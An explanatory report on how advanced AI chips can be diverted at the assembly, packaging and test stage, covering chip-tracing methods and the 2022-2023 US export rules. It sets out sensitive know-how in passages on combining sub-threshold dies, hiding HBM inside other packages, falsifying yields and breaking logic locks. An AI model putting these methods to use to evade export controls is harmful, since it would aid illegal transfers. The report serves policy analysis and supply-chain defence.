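# Diversion of advanced chips during assembly, packaging and testing

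## How a finished wafer becomes a working AI chip, and who holds it at each step

Manufacturers make advanced chips in two stages. In the front end, a factory builds many copies of a chip on a silicon disc called a wafer. In the back end, a plant that often belongs to another company and is in another country cuts the wafer into single chips, or dies, mounts one or more dies in a package, then tests, marks and ships the result. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* explains that the package protects the die, gives it physical strength and connects it to the computer, and counts hundreds of steps in Intel's own assembly and test factories.

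Diversion means sending a controlled item to an unauthorised user or use. Most public discussion of AI chip smuggling concerns finished servers and graphics cards. Assembly, packaging and testing offer other openings, because the goods are still bare dies, stacks of memory or packages without a final label. Someone evading the rules can send these parts to a forbidden buyer, build them into a more powerful product than the declared one, or give them a false identity.

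Few companies carry out the whole process. A chip designer pays a foundry to make the wafers. The largest foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, reports that it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. The foundry may package and test the chips, or a contractor known as an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) may do so. Another manufacturer makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the logic die in an AI processor.

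### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan or Korea

US export law matters most here, even when no part of the chip's journey touches the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls. Its authority over foreign factories comes from the foreign direct product rule, which puts a chip made abroad under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. In practice, the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. As BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), production at the advanced nodes (the newest generations of manufacturing process) requires US technology, software and tools.

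Since October 2022, such a chip has needed a US licence to go to China if it exceeds certain performance thresholds. The controls also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single country. The rule on transfers within a country matters a good deal for the back end, where a die can pass to a new user without crossing a border.

The Entity List names foreign organisations, including the Chinese technology company Huawei, to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. Country Group D:5 covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS considers where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, as well as the delivery address, so a Chinese group does not escape the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

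### From wafer to shipment

When the designer of an AI processor owns no factory, a foundry makes the wafer. The first test, wafer sort, takes place while the finished wafer is still whole, and either the foundry or an OSAT can do it. Fine probes touch each die in turn, and test equipment checks whether it works. According to Amkor's *Test Flow for Advanced Packages* (2017), a white paper from the largest OSAT headquartered in the United States, testers at this point look for functionality rather than performance. The company holding the wafer therefore knows how many good dies are on it, but not yet how well the finished product will run. The results are recorded on a map of the wafer, which the next company in the chain needs to know which dies to pick up.

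By the time the wafer reaches an OSAT, it generally belongs to the OSAT's customer. According to Amkor's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, customers generally consign their wafers and keep both title and the risk of loss. For most of the back end, the OSAT therefore holds silicon it does not own. The factory's own systems count this silicon, but the OSAT's published accounts do not include it in inventories because the OSAT never bought it.

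Designers sometimes delay assembly and keep a die bank, a stock of finished but unpackaged dies, until they know which product they want to build. The designer still owns the dies, but a foundry, an OSAT or a warehouse holds them and records them as a line in its stock ledger. When the dies move, the shipping papers give a description and an export classification, both of which depend heavily on what the designer has declared about the chip.

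Next the OSAT adds small solder bumps for the electrical connections, grinds the wafer thin from the back and cuts it into individual dies. Until the cut, a die's wafer number and position on the wafer identify it. Afterwards, only the factory's records link a die to its wafer, unless the designer has built an identifier into the circuit.

Assembly joins logic dies and HBM stacks into a single AI processor. In TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) method, the dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a connecting layer of fine wiring. SemiAnalysis's *AI Expansion* describes how machines apply flux to the interposer wafer, place the logic and memory dies on its pads, and send the whole wafer through an oven, where the solder melts and sets. In the sequence given by SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki*, the assembly then goes onto a package substrate, which connects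 it to the circuit board, and encapsulation, testing and the addition of cooling parts follow. Assemblers want only dies that have already passed a test ("known good dies"), because one bad die can spoil an expensive package.

The assembler needs exact instructions on which dies go into each package and how many memory stacks go beside them, so it is the first company after the designer that can see what the product really is. It does not need to know who will use the product.

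The OSAT then tests the package in several ways, starting with burn-in, which runs it at high temperature, voltage and frequency to provoke early failures. Final test checks the finished device, and a system-level test can catch defects that the others miss. Amkor expects system-level testing to matter more as packages include more components. The results are also used to grade the chips by performance, so units from the same wafer can become different products at different prices, and some are scrapped. The OSAT records how many units went in, how many passed, at what grade, and how many failed, and this is the most important record for anyone trying to account for the chips. Whether the designer supplied the test program or the OSAT developed it, the designer, who still owns the chips, learns the results mainly from data that the OSAT sends.

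The last steps are marking and dispatch. The packager prints or engraves a part number and usually a date or lot code on the package, and most people who handle the chip after that identify it by this mark. The OSAT can then send the chips back to the designer or ship them directly to the designer's customer, a service that Amkor offers as drop shipment. With drop shipment, the designer owns the chip from the foundry to the sale without ever holding it, and the OSAT ships to an address that the designer supplies.

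### Who can see the finished product

How much the foundry knows about all this depends on who does the packaging.

| Arrangement | Who holds the dies during assembly | What the foundry knows about the finished package |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry packages the chip | The foundry | The number and type of dies, and whether there is HBM |
| The designer sends the foundry's wafers to an OSAT | The OSAT | What the OSAT or the designer reports |
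| The designer takes delivery of bare dies | The designer, then a packager of its choice | What the designer declared when it placed the order |

When the foundry does its own packaging, one company has the silicon from wafer through packaging. TSMC is extending its manufacturing software from its wafer plants to its packaging plants to manage the process from wafer to die. BIS's view is that a foundry in this position knows definitively whether the packaged item exceeds a given number of transistors. In a mixed arrangement, the foundry manages the entire job for the designer but subcontracts some of the packaging to an OSAT. The OSAT then answers to the foundry, which can write reporting duties into the contract.

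Even when a foundry has full custody of a chip, it cannot determine what the chip will be able to do as easily as it can confirm which manufacturing process it used. BIS noted that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and a design file is in any case a poor guide to performance.

If the wafers go to an OSAT of the designer's choosing, the foundry can't see what happens to them after they ship. It knows the process, the die size and the packager's name, but it has to ask how many dies go in each package and whether memory is added. It can still refuse to ship to a particular plant. In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas mention reports that TSMC had halted shipments of orders that were to be packaged in Chinese facilities, even where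 the packager had US approval.

The foundry knows even less about what happens to the chips when the designer takes them as bare dies, because the designer can choose a packager later, in any country, and has no practical need to tell the foundry. A buyer in China could easily find a packager there. US controls have seriously constrained advanced wafer fabrication in China, but that step, the hardest for China, is already complete when the die leaves the foundry. In assembly, packaging and test, Asia Times reported, China has a large market presence and sophisticated technology.

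TSMC made the same general point to shareholders in its annual report for 2025. It wrote that its place in the supply chain limits what it can see of the final products and their users, and that foundries may be unable to verify independently the features on which export controls depend. A company under scrutiny has an interest in saying this, because it could help in a later defence. But BIS, which has the opposite interest, came to much the same conclusion about foundries that do not control the final packaging. Lin and Harithas likewise describe a system in which foundries had relied on their customers' own statements about performance. The limit on what foundries can see therefore seems real, though this does not settle whether they tried hard enough to find out more.

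### Four forms of diversion

Back-end diversion takes four forms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Re-routing is the simplest form of diversion. Dies or wafers go to someone other than the declared recipient, straight from the foundry, out of a die bank, or on the way to or from a packager. It usually needs a false statement at the start, because a foundry would not knowingly take an order for a forbidden buyer. The customer may be a shell company, or a genuine design firm that misstates what the chip can do. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) recounts how AI silicon made by TSMC reached Huawei through intermediaries. TSMC was more guarded, telling the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that one type of chip it had made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted entity or built into such an entity's product.

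Dies can also go into a more powerful package than the one declared. In an illustration that named no company, BIS described a customer who orders a die with a transistor count just below the level that would raise a warning at the foundry, then hires an OSAT to build it into a package that exceeds the performance limit. For example, two dies with 40 billion transistors each would both fall below a warning level of 50 billion, but together they would make a package with 80 billion. The closest documented case is again Huawei's, because those dies ended up inside its AI processors. The public evidence for combining dies this way seems to rest largely on that case.

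A controlled part can travel inside another package that looks harmless or faces looser rules, then be removed at the destination. The evidence for this concerns memory rather than logic chips. Reports from 2024 and 2025 describe HBM going to China inside other packages. The method relies on customs officers and export lawyers treating the package as a unit, since they rarely have reason to ask what each piece of silicon inside would be worth alone.

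The remaining form of diversion is falsifying the marking on the package or the count of units. A chip can carry the part number of a weaker product. A packager can report good units as rejects and sell them, or make more units than the designer ordered without reporting the surplus. The published cases at the packaging stage involve other kinds of chip, and none involving AI processors is publicly known. This absence is hard to interpret. Missing AI processors should be easier to notice because the chips are few and expensive and their designers watch yields closely. But the OSAT itself keeps the test record that would reveal a false reject.

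## Relabelled and overproduced chips before 2022, and the methods for tracing them

Chips with false marks or false histories were a familiar problem long before the US controls of October 2022. The victim was typically an honest buyer, often a military one, who paid for a new chip and got a used or inferior one. In *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described counterfeiting generally as misrepresenting a part's "identity or pedigree". Under that definition, a genuine die with a false history is also counterfeit.

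In *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014) reviewed what researchers and test laboratories knew about the trade in counterfeit chips. They compiled published incident data and test methods and sorted illicit chips into seven classes, six of which are relevant here.

| Class | What the buyer gets | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip sold as new | After the back end, when someone pulls it off an old circuit board and marks it again |
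| Remarked | A chip with a false part number, grade or date | Marking, or a later imitation of that step |
| Overproduced | A chip made outside the designer's contract | The foundry, assembly or test |
| Rejected but sold | A chip that failed a test or missed its specification | Wafer sort or final test |
| Cloned | An unauthorised copy of the design | Design and wafer fabrication, although the copy still needs a packager |
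| Forged documents | A chip with false certificates or a false revision history | Dispatch, or any later sale |

The remaining class, tampered chips, covers chips with hidden circuits or altered software. It has little to do with diversion, since a buyer barred from purchasing a chip still wants it to work as designed.

In practice the classes overlap. If a packager reports a good die as a reject and then sells it, the chip is recorded as scrap but is actually overproduced. Such a chip may be less reliable than one sold legitimately. According to *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025), overproduced chips have the same specification as the original, but a maker who sells them on the black market has no obligation to validate them fully.

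Guin and colleagues cite an estimate that counterfeits make up around 1% of semiconductor sales, and report that recycled and remarked chips account for more than 80% of incidents. The second figure is probably too high, and overproduction by foundries and packagers undercounted, because people report only the counterfeits they detect. A recycled chip has scratches, old solder and signs of wear, while an overproduced chip comes off the same line as the legitimate ones and may show nothing unusual.

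### The Senate inquiry of 2012

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) produced the best-known official account of the problem. Its staff spent a year examining the US military's supply chain and found about 1,800 cases of suspect electronic parts, involving more than 1 million parts from more than 650 suppliers. The transactions dated from 2009 and 2010, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). The staff traced well over 100 of the cases back from seller to seller, and more than 70% of the suspect parts in those cases led to China. The cases were not a random sample, and China refused the staff visas, so these numbers reflect only what investigators could find and don't measure how common counterfeits were.

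Two of the cases show how easily a chip's history can be lost. In one, suspect parts in filters meant for a Navy helicopter had changed hands five times before a subcontractor of the defence company Raytheon bought them. Neither Raytheon nor the Pentagon knew that the parts came from a firm in Shenzhen until the committee investigated. In another, a Chinese supplier chose 18 memory chips and sent them for testing to the US distributor of L-3 Communications, another defence contractor. The samples passed as authentic, and the supplier then sold more than ten thousand chips. Under its procedures at the time, L-3 could accept these without further independent tests.

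Companies that found suspect parts usually did not report them. The Pentagon ran a database in which government and industry could warn each other, but it received only 271 reports in the two years.

### Marks on the surface

The simplest way to identify a chip is by a mark that the packager prints or engraves on it. T19, a standard for such marks from the industry association SEMI (2011), provides for a unique code on each device and covers both bare dies and finished packages. Marking requires only the packager's cooperation, and anyone can read the mark. But the mark proves very little, because counterfeiters can remove it and print another.

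Laboratories look for the traces that remarking leaves. Guin and colleagues describe faint remains of the old mark visible under a microscope, residue from blasting powder, and X-ray images showing dies of different sizes in two packages from the same lot. The tests are slow, some destroy the chip, and many rely on an expert's judgement. One industry group found that one laboratory had called a chip counterfeit when another had called it authentic.

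Electrical tests can reveal wear. In one experiment that Guin and colleagues summarise, researchers took 49 measurements on each of 313 microprocessors when new and again at four points during burn-in, which imitates ageing. A classifier trained on half of the new chips separated new from aged ones without error. Such tests can help identify recycled parts, but not diverted AI dies, because those are new.

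Some marks are harder to imitate, such as the ink containing scrambled plant DNA that the US Defense Department required suppliers to put on components. An inspector can quickly check whether the ink glows under a certain light, but counterfeiters could copy the glow, and the laboratory test of the DNA itself is slow and costly. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) argues for testing finished chips from the outside with methods that do not depend on the chip's design. Such tests could help an inspector who has the chip but no information from its designer.

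### Codes inside the die, and records of where it went

A designer can identify the die itself with an electronic chip ID (ECID), a number that the manufacturer writes permanently into the silicon, typically by blowing tiny fuses during testing. The number can include the die's coordinates on its wafer. It stays the same if the die is repackaged, which matters when genuine silicon turns up in an unexpected product, as TSMC's did in Huawei's processors.

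A fused number works only if the designer provides the circuit, the test house writes the code, and someone keeps the database needed to interpret the number. The number can also be copied. Guin and colleagues warn that reverse-engineering tools let an attacker read an identifier stored in a chip, even an encrypted one.

Most tracing relies on records as well as codes. The factory can record which package each die went into and add this to the map from wafer sort. SEMI's E142 standard covers such maps. In *Single Device Traceability in Assembly without ECID*, Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, which sells software for analysing chip-manufacturing data, describes how such tracing can work even for dies without a fused code.

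A later standard, T23, links the records of different companies. It covers everything from single chips to stacks of several, and requires each device to have a unique identity from manufacture to the finished system (SEMI, 2019). In an example from SEMI's *Single Device Traceability Task Force*, a module fails and the chip designer sends the module's identity code to the OSAT. The OSAT returns its manufacturing data and the codes of the dies inside, which the designer then uses to request the foundries' data.

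The task force that drafted T23 wanted to find the causes of faults without giving away trade secrets, so the code omits what the device is, how many were shipped and which lot they came from. A company gets those details only from a business partner, under a confidentiality agreement, so a customs officer cannot identify a device from its T23 code alone. The OSAT may not know what a die does either, and the designer may not want it to know. The task force left anti-counterfeiting for later work.

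A packager that keeps the records can defeat a system of this kind by falsifying them, without breaking any code. Unintentional gaps in the records also weaken the system, and they can arise because each manufacturing and packaging step adds new identifiers that companies must keep linked. Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps In The IC Supply Chain* warns that missing links let in counterfeit and substandard parts.

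### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function (PUF) replaces the stored number with a measurement. No two dies are exactly alike, because manufacturing leaves random differences in the speed of their wires and transistors. In one common design, a signal enters two paths of equal length at the same moment, and a small circuit at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which path was faster. An input called the challenge sets the routes, so each challenge compares a different pair of paths.

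While the chip is still in trusted hands, someone runs many challenges on it and stores the responses. To check the chip later, the database owner picks a stored challenge that no earlier check has used and compares the new response with the stored one. A match is good evidence that this is the same piece of silicon, but it does not show who has the chip now or whether they obtained it lawfully.

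The designer must build the circuit into the chip, the tester must enrol each chip honestly, and the database owner must be willing to answer queries years later. Heat, unstable voltage and ageing can make a genuine chip give a wrong response. An attacker who sees enough challenges and responses can also train a model to predict other responses, so newer designs limit or disguise the data that leaves the chip.

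### Activation keys

Hardware metering is meant to count chips as well as identify them. In passive metering, the designer gives each chip an identity and looks for duplicate or unregistered identities. In active metering, the chip does not work properly until the designer supplies a key.

The classic proposal is *EPIC* (2008), by Roy, Koushanfar and Markov. It adds XOR gates throughout the circuit, each of which passes a signal unchanged or inverts it, depending on one bit of a key. A chip with the wrong key therefore computes the wrong results. The designer, the foundry and each chip have their own cryptographic keys, which the designer uses to control activation. Unless someone breaks the scheme, the number of working chips can't exceed the number the designer has activated.

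Locks of this type have proved vulnerable to attack. The best-known attack uses a SAT solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The attacker needs the plan of the locked circuit, perhaps leaked from the foundry, and one working chip bought on the market. The solver finds an input for which two candidate keys would give different outputs. The attacker feeds that input to the working chip, rules out every key that would give a different output from the chip's, and repeats the process until the remaining keys all give the same output for every possible input.

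A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but a single input can rule out a very large number of them. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) therefore argues that key length is an inadequate measure of security and recommends reporting the time and number of queries an attack needs.

Researchers responded with locks that let an attacker rule out only one wrong key per query. Such a lock has to produce errors on very few inputs, and the circuitry for this leaves a recognisable trace in the chip's design. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) describes how attackers broke these locks by analysing their structure, and *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) gives a similar account. Lopez (2025), in *K-Gate Lock*, proposes applying several keys at different times and reports that the resulting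 lock withstands attacks that use a working chip. Earlier locks also seemed secure until someone found a way to break them, so a new design deserves some caution.

Foundries and packagers can also get round activation keys without any mathematics. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014) observe in *CSST* that most of these schemes require the foundry and the packager to unlock a chip before testing it. The two companies can then falsely report that many chips failed and ask for more keys.

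### How a small lie about yield creates unrecorded chips

Yield is the share of chips left after the factory discards the failures. The University of Florida's *Hardware Metering* (2018), a set of lecture slides, notes that the foundry decides or predicts the yield. An OSAT that does the testing also decides or predicts it.

In a hypothetical example, a designer sends 10,000 wafers with 80 dies each to a company that tests and packages them. The true yield is 60%, but the company reports 58%.

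| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dies received | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Good dies | 480,000 | 464,000 |
| Rejects | 320,000 | 336,000 |

The false report omits 16,000 good dies, or 1.6 per wafer. A designer that hoped for a 60% yield and sees 58% has no particular reason to suspect theft, because defects cluster and yields drift as a process changes. If every die failed independently, chance would normally move the total by only a few hundred dies, and 16,000 would be far too many to attribute to luck.

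An auditor would do better to start with the scrap. The company has reported 336,000 rejects, so if it has sold 16,000 of them, it can show the auditor only 320,000. It might replace the missing rejects with other waste, so the auditor should read the fused code on each reject that has one and watch the rejects being destroyed. If the company says it has already destroyed them, the auditor has no evidence beyond that statement.

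If the good dies are still in the reject bin, retesting will find them. They make up about 4.8% of the reported rejects, so a random sample of 100 would contain about five on average and would have less than a 1% chance of containing none. Some dies that really failed the first test also pass a second, so a handful of passes is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove fraud.

The auditor can also compare the final wafer maps with the raw files from the test machines to find dies that passed but were later recorded as failures. If the foundry did the wafer sort, its map gives a count that the packager did not produce. The auditor can check purchases too, because packaging 16,000 extra dies as AI processors requires substrates, interposers and HBM. But if the packager sells the dies bare, those purchases will appear in another company's books, possibly in another country.

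### Secure split test

*Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly* (Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor, 2013) describes a procedure designed to prevent factories from misreporting test results. The factory still runs the tests, but only the designer can tell which chips passed.

Each chip generates its own random number. The foundry sends that number to the designer, who returns a test key made for that chip. The chip scrambles its test results under this key, so the foundry can't read them and passes them to the designer, who works out whether the die is good. The packager repeats this exchange after assembly. The designer then sends a final key for each good chip, and the rest stay locked.

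The drawback is that the foundry and the packager must each stop and wait for a key for every die. The revised version by Rahman and colleagues lets each chip encrypt its own random number with the designer's public key. The factory can test a whole batch, send all the chip IDs and scrambled results together, and receive the verdicts in one message. After packaging, the designer changes the scrambling so a packager can't skip the test and send back the foundry's earlier results.

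In the hypothetical above, the packager would gain nothing by making a good die appear to fail its tests. The designer would record a failure and withhold the key, leaving the packager with a locked chip. Unlike the other methods, split test therefore proves that the designer approved every working chip, but only as long as nobody breaks the lock. It uses XOR gates much as *EPIC* does, and later attacks on such gates may weaken it too, although each chip in split test has a different key.

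It also requires the designer to add circuits to the chip and take part in every production run, and the foundry and packager to change how they test. Plaza and Markov (2014) looked for a less demanding method, a lock that lets an untrusted company test a chip before activation, and demonstrated an attack in the same paper. Guin and colleagues noted in 2014 that industry had not put many of the protective methods into production.

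### Packages of several dies

Most of these methods date from a time when a package usually held one die. The firm that assembles an AI processor can't add a lock to another company's dies, so *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) concludes that logic locking and metering do not directly apply to packages built from several companies' dies.

The same researchers have published a series of alternatives. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) gives each die a secret signature. When the finished package starts up, the dies encode their signatures, and a trusted die checks the result without access to the signatures themselves. If a signature does not match, the system disables that die. The added circuits took up an average of 3.05% of the chip area in five test designs. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) divides the checking among several dies, so an attacker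 who controls one of them can't decide the outcome.

*InterPUF* moves the fingerprint into the interposer. Its enrolment procedure is the most useful part for accounting for packages, because it takes place on the OSAT's own test machine. The machine runs a signed program, and a security module signs a record that ties the package's fingerprint to a device number, wafer and lot. The record goes to the designer, and the OSAT keeps only the pass or fail result and non-sensitive logs. If the OSAT later falsified an enrolled package's history, its account would conflict with the signed record held by the designer.

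The evidence for *InterPUF* comes from simulation. In five simulated chips, repeated measurements agreed about 98% of the time, and an attack trained on 8,000 challenges predicted new responses no better than chance. That attack used logistic regression, a fairly simple method. The design also needs an interposer with reconfigurable wiring, which is still mostly a subject of research.

In principle, a die that does not run beside an unapproved die could also prevent someone from building a more powerful package than the one declared. The designer, or the company that assembles the system, would decide which dies to approve. *SAFE-SiP* states that it "strictly verifies provenance rather than vendor trustworthiness".

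### When the buyer takes part in the diversion

All of these methods work only if an honest party wants to find the false chip. In the Senate's cases, the buyer wanted a genuine part and would have rejected a fake. Under T23, the customer reads each code and sends back any device whose code is missing or does not match the shipping papers. A buyer who has arranged to receive forbidden chips will not check the codes or return the chips. These chips are also genuine, so they will pass any authenticity test.

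Keys fail for a similar reason. Metering and split test give the designer control over activation, on the assumption that the designer is the victim. If the company that ordered the dies is a front for a forbidden buyer, it holds the keys and can unlock every chip, even if the foundry follows the procedure perfectly. Newer work on packages has the same problem. *SAFE-SiP* considers three combinations of trusted and untrusted companies, and in each of them either the system integrator or the outside vendors are honest. In export diversion, the designer, packager and customer may all want the same illegal sale.

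The methods are still useful when the designer is honest. Split test would hinder a packager who sells false rejects, whether to China or at home. If a distributor resells genuine processors, investigators can use a fused code to trace them to the distributor, provided the designer recorded which chips it sold to whom and is willing to share those records. T23 does not require the designer to share them. Investigators also need the chip in hand to read the code, and a processor running in a Chinese data centre is hard to obtain.

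## The 2022 and 2023 export rules and the gap between a die and a packaged chip

When the buyer is complicit in the diversion, tracing methods offer little protection and much depends on the export licence. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the chip's score under US law. BIS introduced a scoring method in October 2022 and replaced it a year later. Under both methods, a packager could raise a chip's score by combining dies after they had left the foundry.

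### The October 2022 test

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry called 3A090 to the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of goods that can require an export licence. The entry covered chips that met two conditions. First, the number of trillions of operations the chip performed per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip performing 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers met this condition, as did one performing 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting working memory.

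The condition on data exchange made sense because companies train large AI models on many chips that constantly pass results to each other. But a chip with slower links could keep all its computing power and stay outside 3A090. The Georgetown University research centre CSET notes that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, had designed its chips for China around this limit. This was legal and required no deception.

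The 2022 rule covered unpackaged silicon. Under a note in the same part of the list, exporters had to judge a wafer, finished or unfinished, against the same limits as other electronics once its function had been determined. A foundry therefore could not send China a wafer of forbidden processors on the grounds that they were not yet packaged. But the limits seem to apply to the silicon as exported, and a die that will later share a package with others has a lower score than the finished package.

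### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023, BIS (2023) dropped the condition on data exchange and rewrote the measure of computing power as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in neural network arithmetic. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets conventionally count this step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result. The exporter also adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip.

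Suppose a chip has 100,000 units that each complete one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, and it runs at 1.5 gigahertz. It performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800.

The 2023 rule added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area is the total area of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing processes. For a package of several dies, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* of December 2023 instructs the exporter to add the areas of all such logic dies, including those stacked on one another, and to leave out HBM and any dies with older, planar transistors. Memory built into a logic die counts as part of that die.

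BIS added performance density to stop buyers from getting around the limit by buying more, smaller data-centre chips that would be equally powerful when combined. The two measures together give four ways for a chip to fall under 3A090.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
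| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres.

To sell a data-centre chip in 3A090.a to China, an exporter needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. For a data-centre chip in 3A090.b, the exporter could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether it could ship without a licence. Exporters could not use this route for sales to companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, or to military users.

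### One die, two dies, three dies

In a hypothetical example, a foundry makes a die for data-centre use with a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 750 mm², on a process with non-planar transistors. A packager can sell the die alone or put two or three such dies in one package.

| Product | TPP | Logic area | Performance density | Status under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One die | 2,300 | 750 mm² | 3.07 | Below every threshold |
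| Two dies in a package | 4,600 | 1,500 mm² | 3.07 | 3A090.b |
| Three dies in a package | 6,900 | 2,250 mm² | 3.07 | 3A090.a |

The single die has more than the 1,600 TPP that two of the tests require, but its density is below the 3.2 and 5.92 that those tests also require. Its TPP is below 2,400, so it does not meet the first test of 3A090.b either. A package with two dies has a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density above 1.6, which is enough for 3A090.b. With three dies, the TPP is above 4,800 and the density no longer matters. Packaging affects whether a product meets these tests because the rule treats a multichip product as one integrated circuit and adds up the TPP of everything in it.

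The density does not change as dies are added, because performance and area grow together. A density threshold can catch a small, powerful die, but it does not account for how many dies someone will later combine. If the die in the example were smaller than about 719 mm², its density would exceed 3.2 and it would fall under 3A090.b by itself. A die with a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 250 mm² has a density of 6, but it is not caught by any of the tests because its TPP is below 1,600. Two of them in one package have a TPP of 3,000 and the same density, so the package falls under 3A090.a.

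The legal status of a die can depend on what happens after it leaves the foundry. If a packager in Malaysia puts three of the 750 mm² dies together, it needs a licence to send the result to China. If the packager is in China, the controlled product is first made inside the country the rule was meant to keep it out of, and nothing that crossed the border reached the 3A090 thresholds. Other rules could still forbid the shipment of the dies, most obviously the Entity List if they were for a listed company, but the foundry would need to know who the real customer was.

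Honest designers also plan around the limits, so an order for a die just below a threshold does not prove bad faith. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents US chip companies, argued that BIS had historically reserved the word "evasion" for deceptive or otherwise illegitimate conduct. It objected to newer BIS statements that could be read as forbidding companies to avoid licence requirements by lawful planning. Its members have an interest in a narrow definition because they sell chips designed this way. Still, the distinction is hard for a foundry to apply, because the same order could come from a law-abiding designer or a front company.

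Controlled chips could also be in China legally for back-end work. A temporary general licence in the 2023 rule allowed assembly, testing and distribution at plants in China whose owners were based elsewhere, provided the chips were ultimately for use outside China by non-Chinese companies. It was due to expire at the end of 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked what BIS expected of an exporter who did not know the ultimate use, for example when chips went to a server manufacturer that sold to distributors, who sold to their own customers.

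### Red Flag 19

BIS publishes a list of red flags to help exporters recognise suspicious orders. In 2023, it added Red Flag 19 for foundries. The flag applied when a foundry knew that a product it was making, or had been asked to make, at an advanced plant would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, and that the customer was headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. BIS chose these criteria because it believed at the time that a foundry would already know or could easily determine whether they were met, and that meeting them strongly suggested a controlled chip.

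The flag required the foundry to investigate before going ahead with the order, typically by asking the customer for more information about the product, its use and its destination. If the foundry established that the product was outside the controls, it could proceed. If doubts remained, it could ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence, although BIS encouraged foundries to try to resolve the matter themselves first. BIS also provided a model certificate that companies in a supply chain could give each other, stating how the foreign direct product rule applied to an item. Such a certificate records a customer's statement, which can still be false.

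BIS gave foundries two ways to estimate the number of transistors on a die. The simpler way is to multiply the manufacturing process's transistor density by the die's area. If a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 500 mm² die has at most 45 billion. The true figure may be much lower, but if the result is below the limit, the foundry can be confident that the die is too. For borderline cases, BIS suggested estimating the number from the customer's layout file with standard design-checking software.

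BIS had already considered packages with several dies. If a foundry knew that several of its dies would share a package, it had to add up their transistors, but it did not have to count other manufacturers' dies. A package with dies from two foundries could therefore exceed 50 billion transistors without either foundry having to count that many.

The larger weakness, as BIS stressed, was that Red Flag 19 applied only to a company that knew the criteria were met. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a foundry could not avoid the red flag by ignoring strong signs. But a foundry that ships its wafers to an outside packager may have no good evidence about the HBM or the number of dies.

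The flag also depended on where the customer had its headquarters, but BIS had not defined "headquarters". The Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether an exporter could rely on a company's own website and whether it had to check again later. In explaining the rule, BIS also mentioned customers whose ultimate parent company was in one of the listed countries, but the published text of the flag mentioned only the customer's own headquarters. A front company based elsewhere would not trigger the flag under that wording.

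### What BIS found wrong in January 2025

In the preamble to its January 2025 rule, BIS conceded that its red flags and technical guidance had not fully enabled foundries to determine whether a chip exceeded the limits of 3A090. Part of the problem was that Red Flag 19 did not help foundries check customers' claims about chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, even though BIS had found that such chips could reach the controlled level of performance. A transistor count is only a rough guide to TPP because a designer can devote more of the transistors to arithmetic and fewer to other functions.

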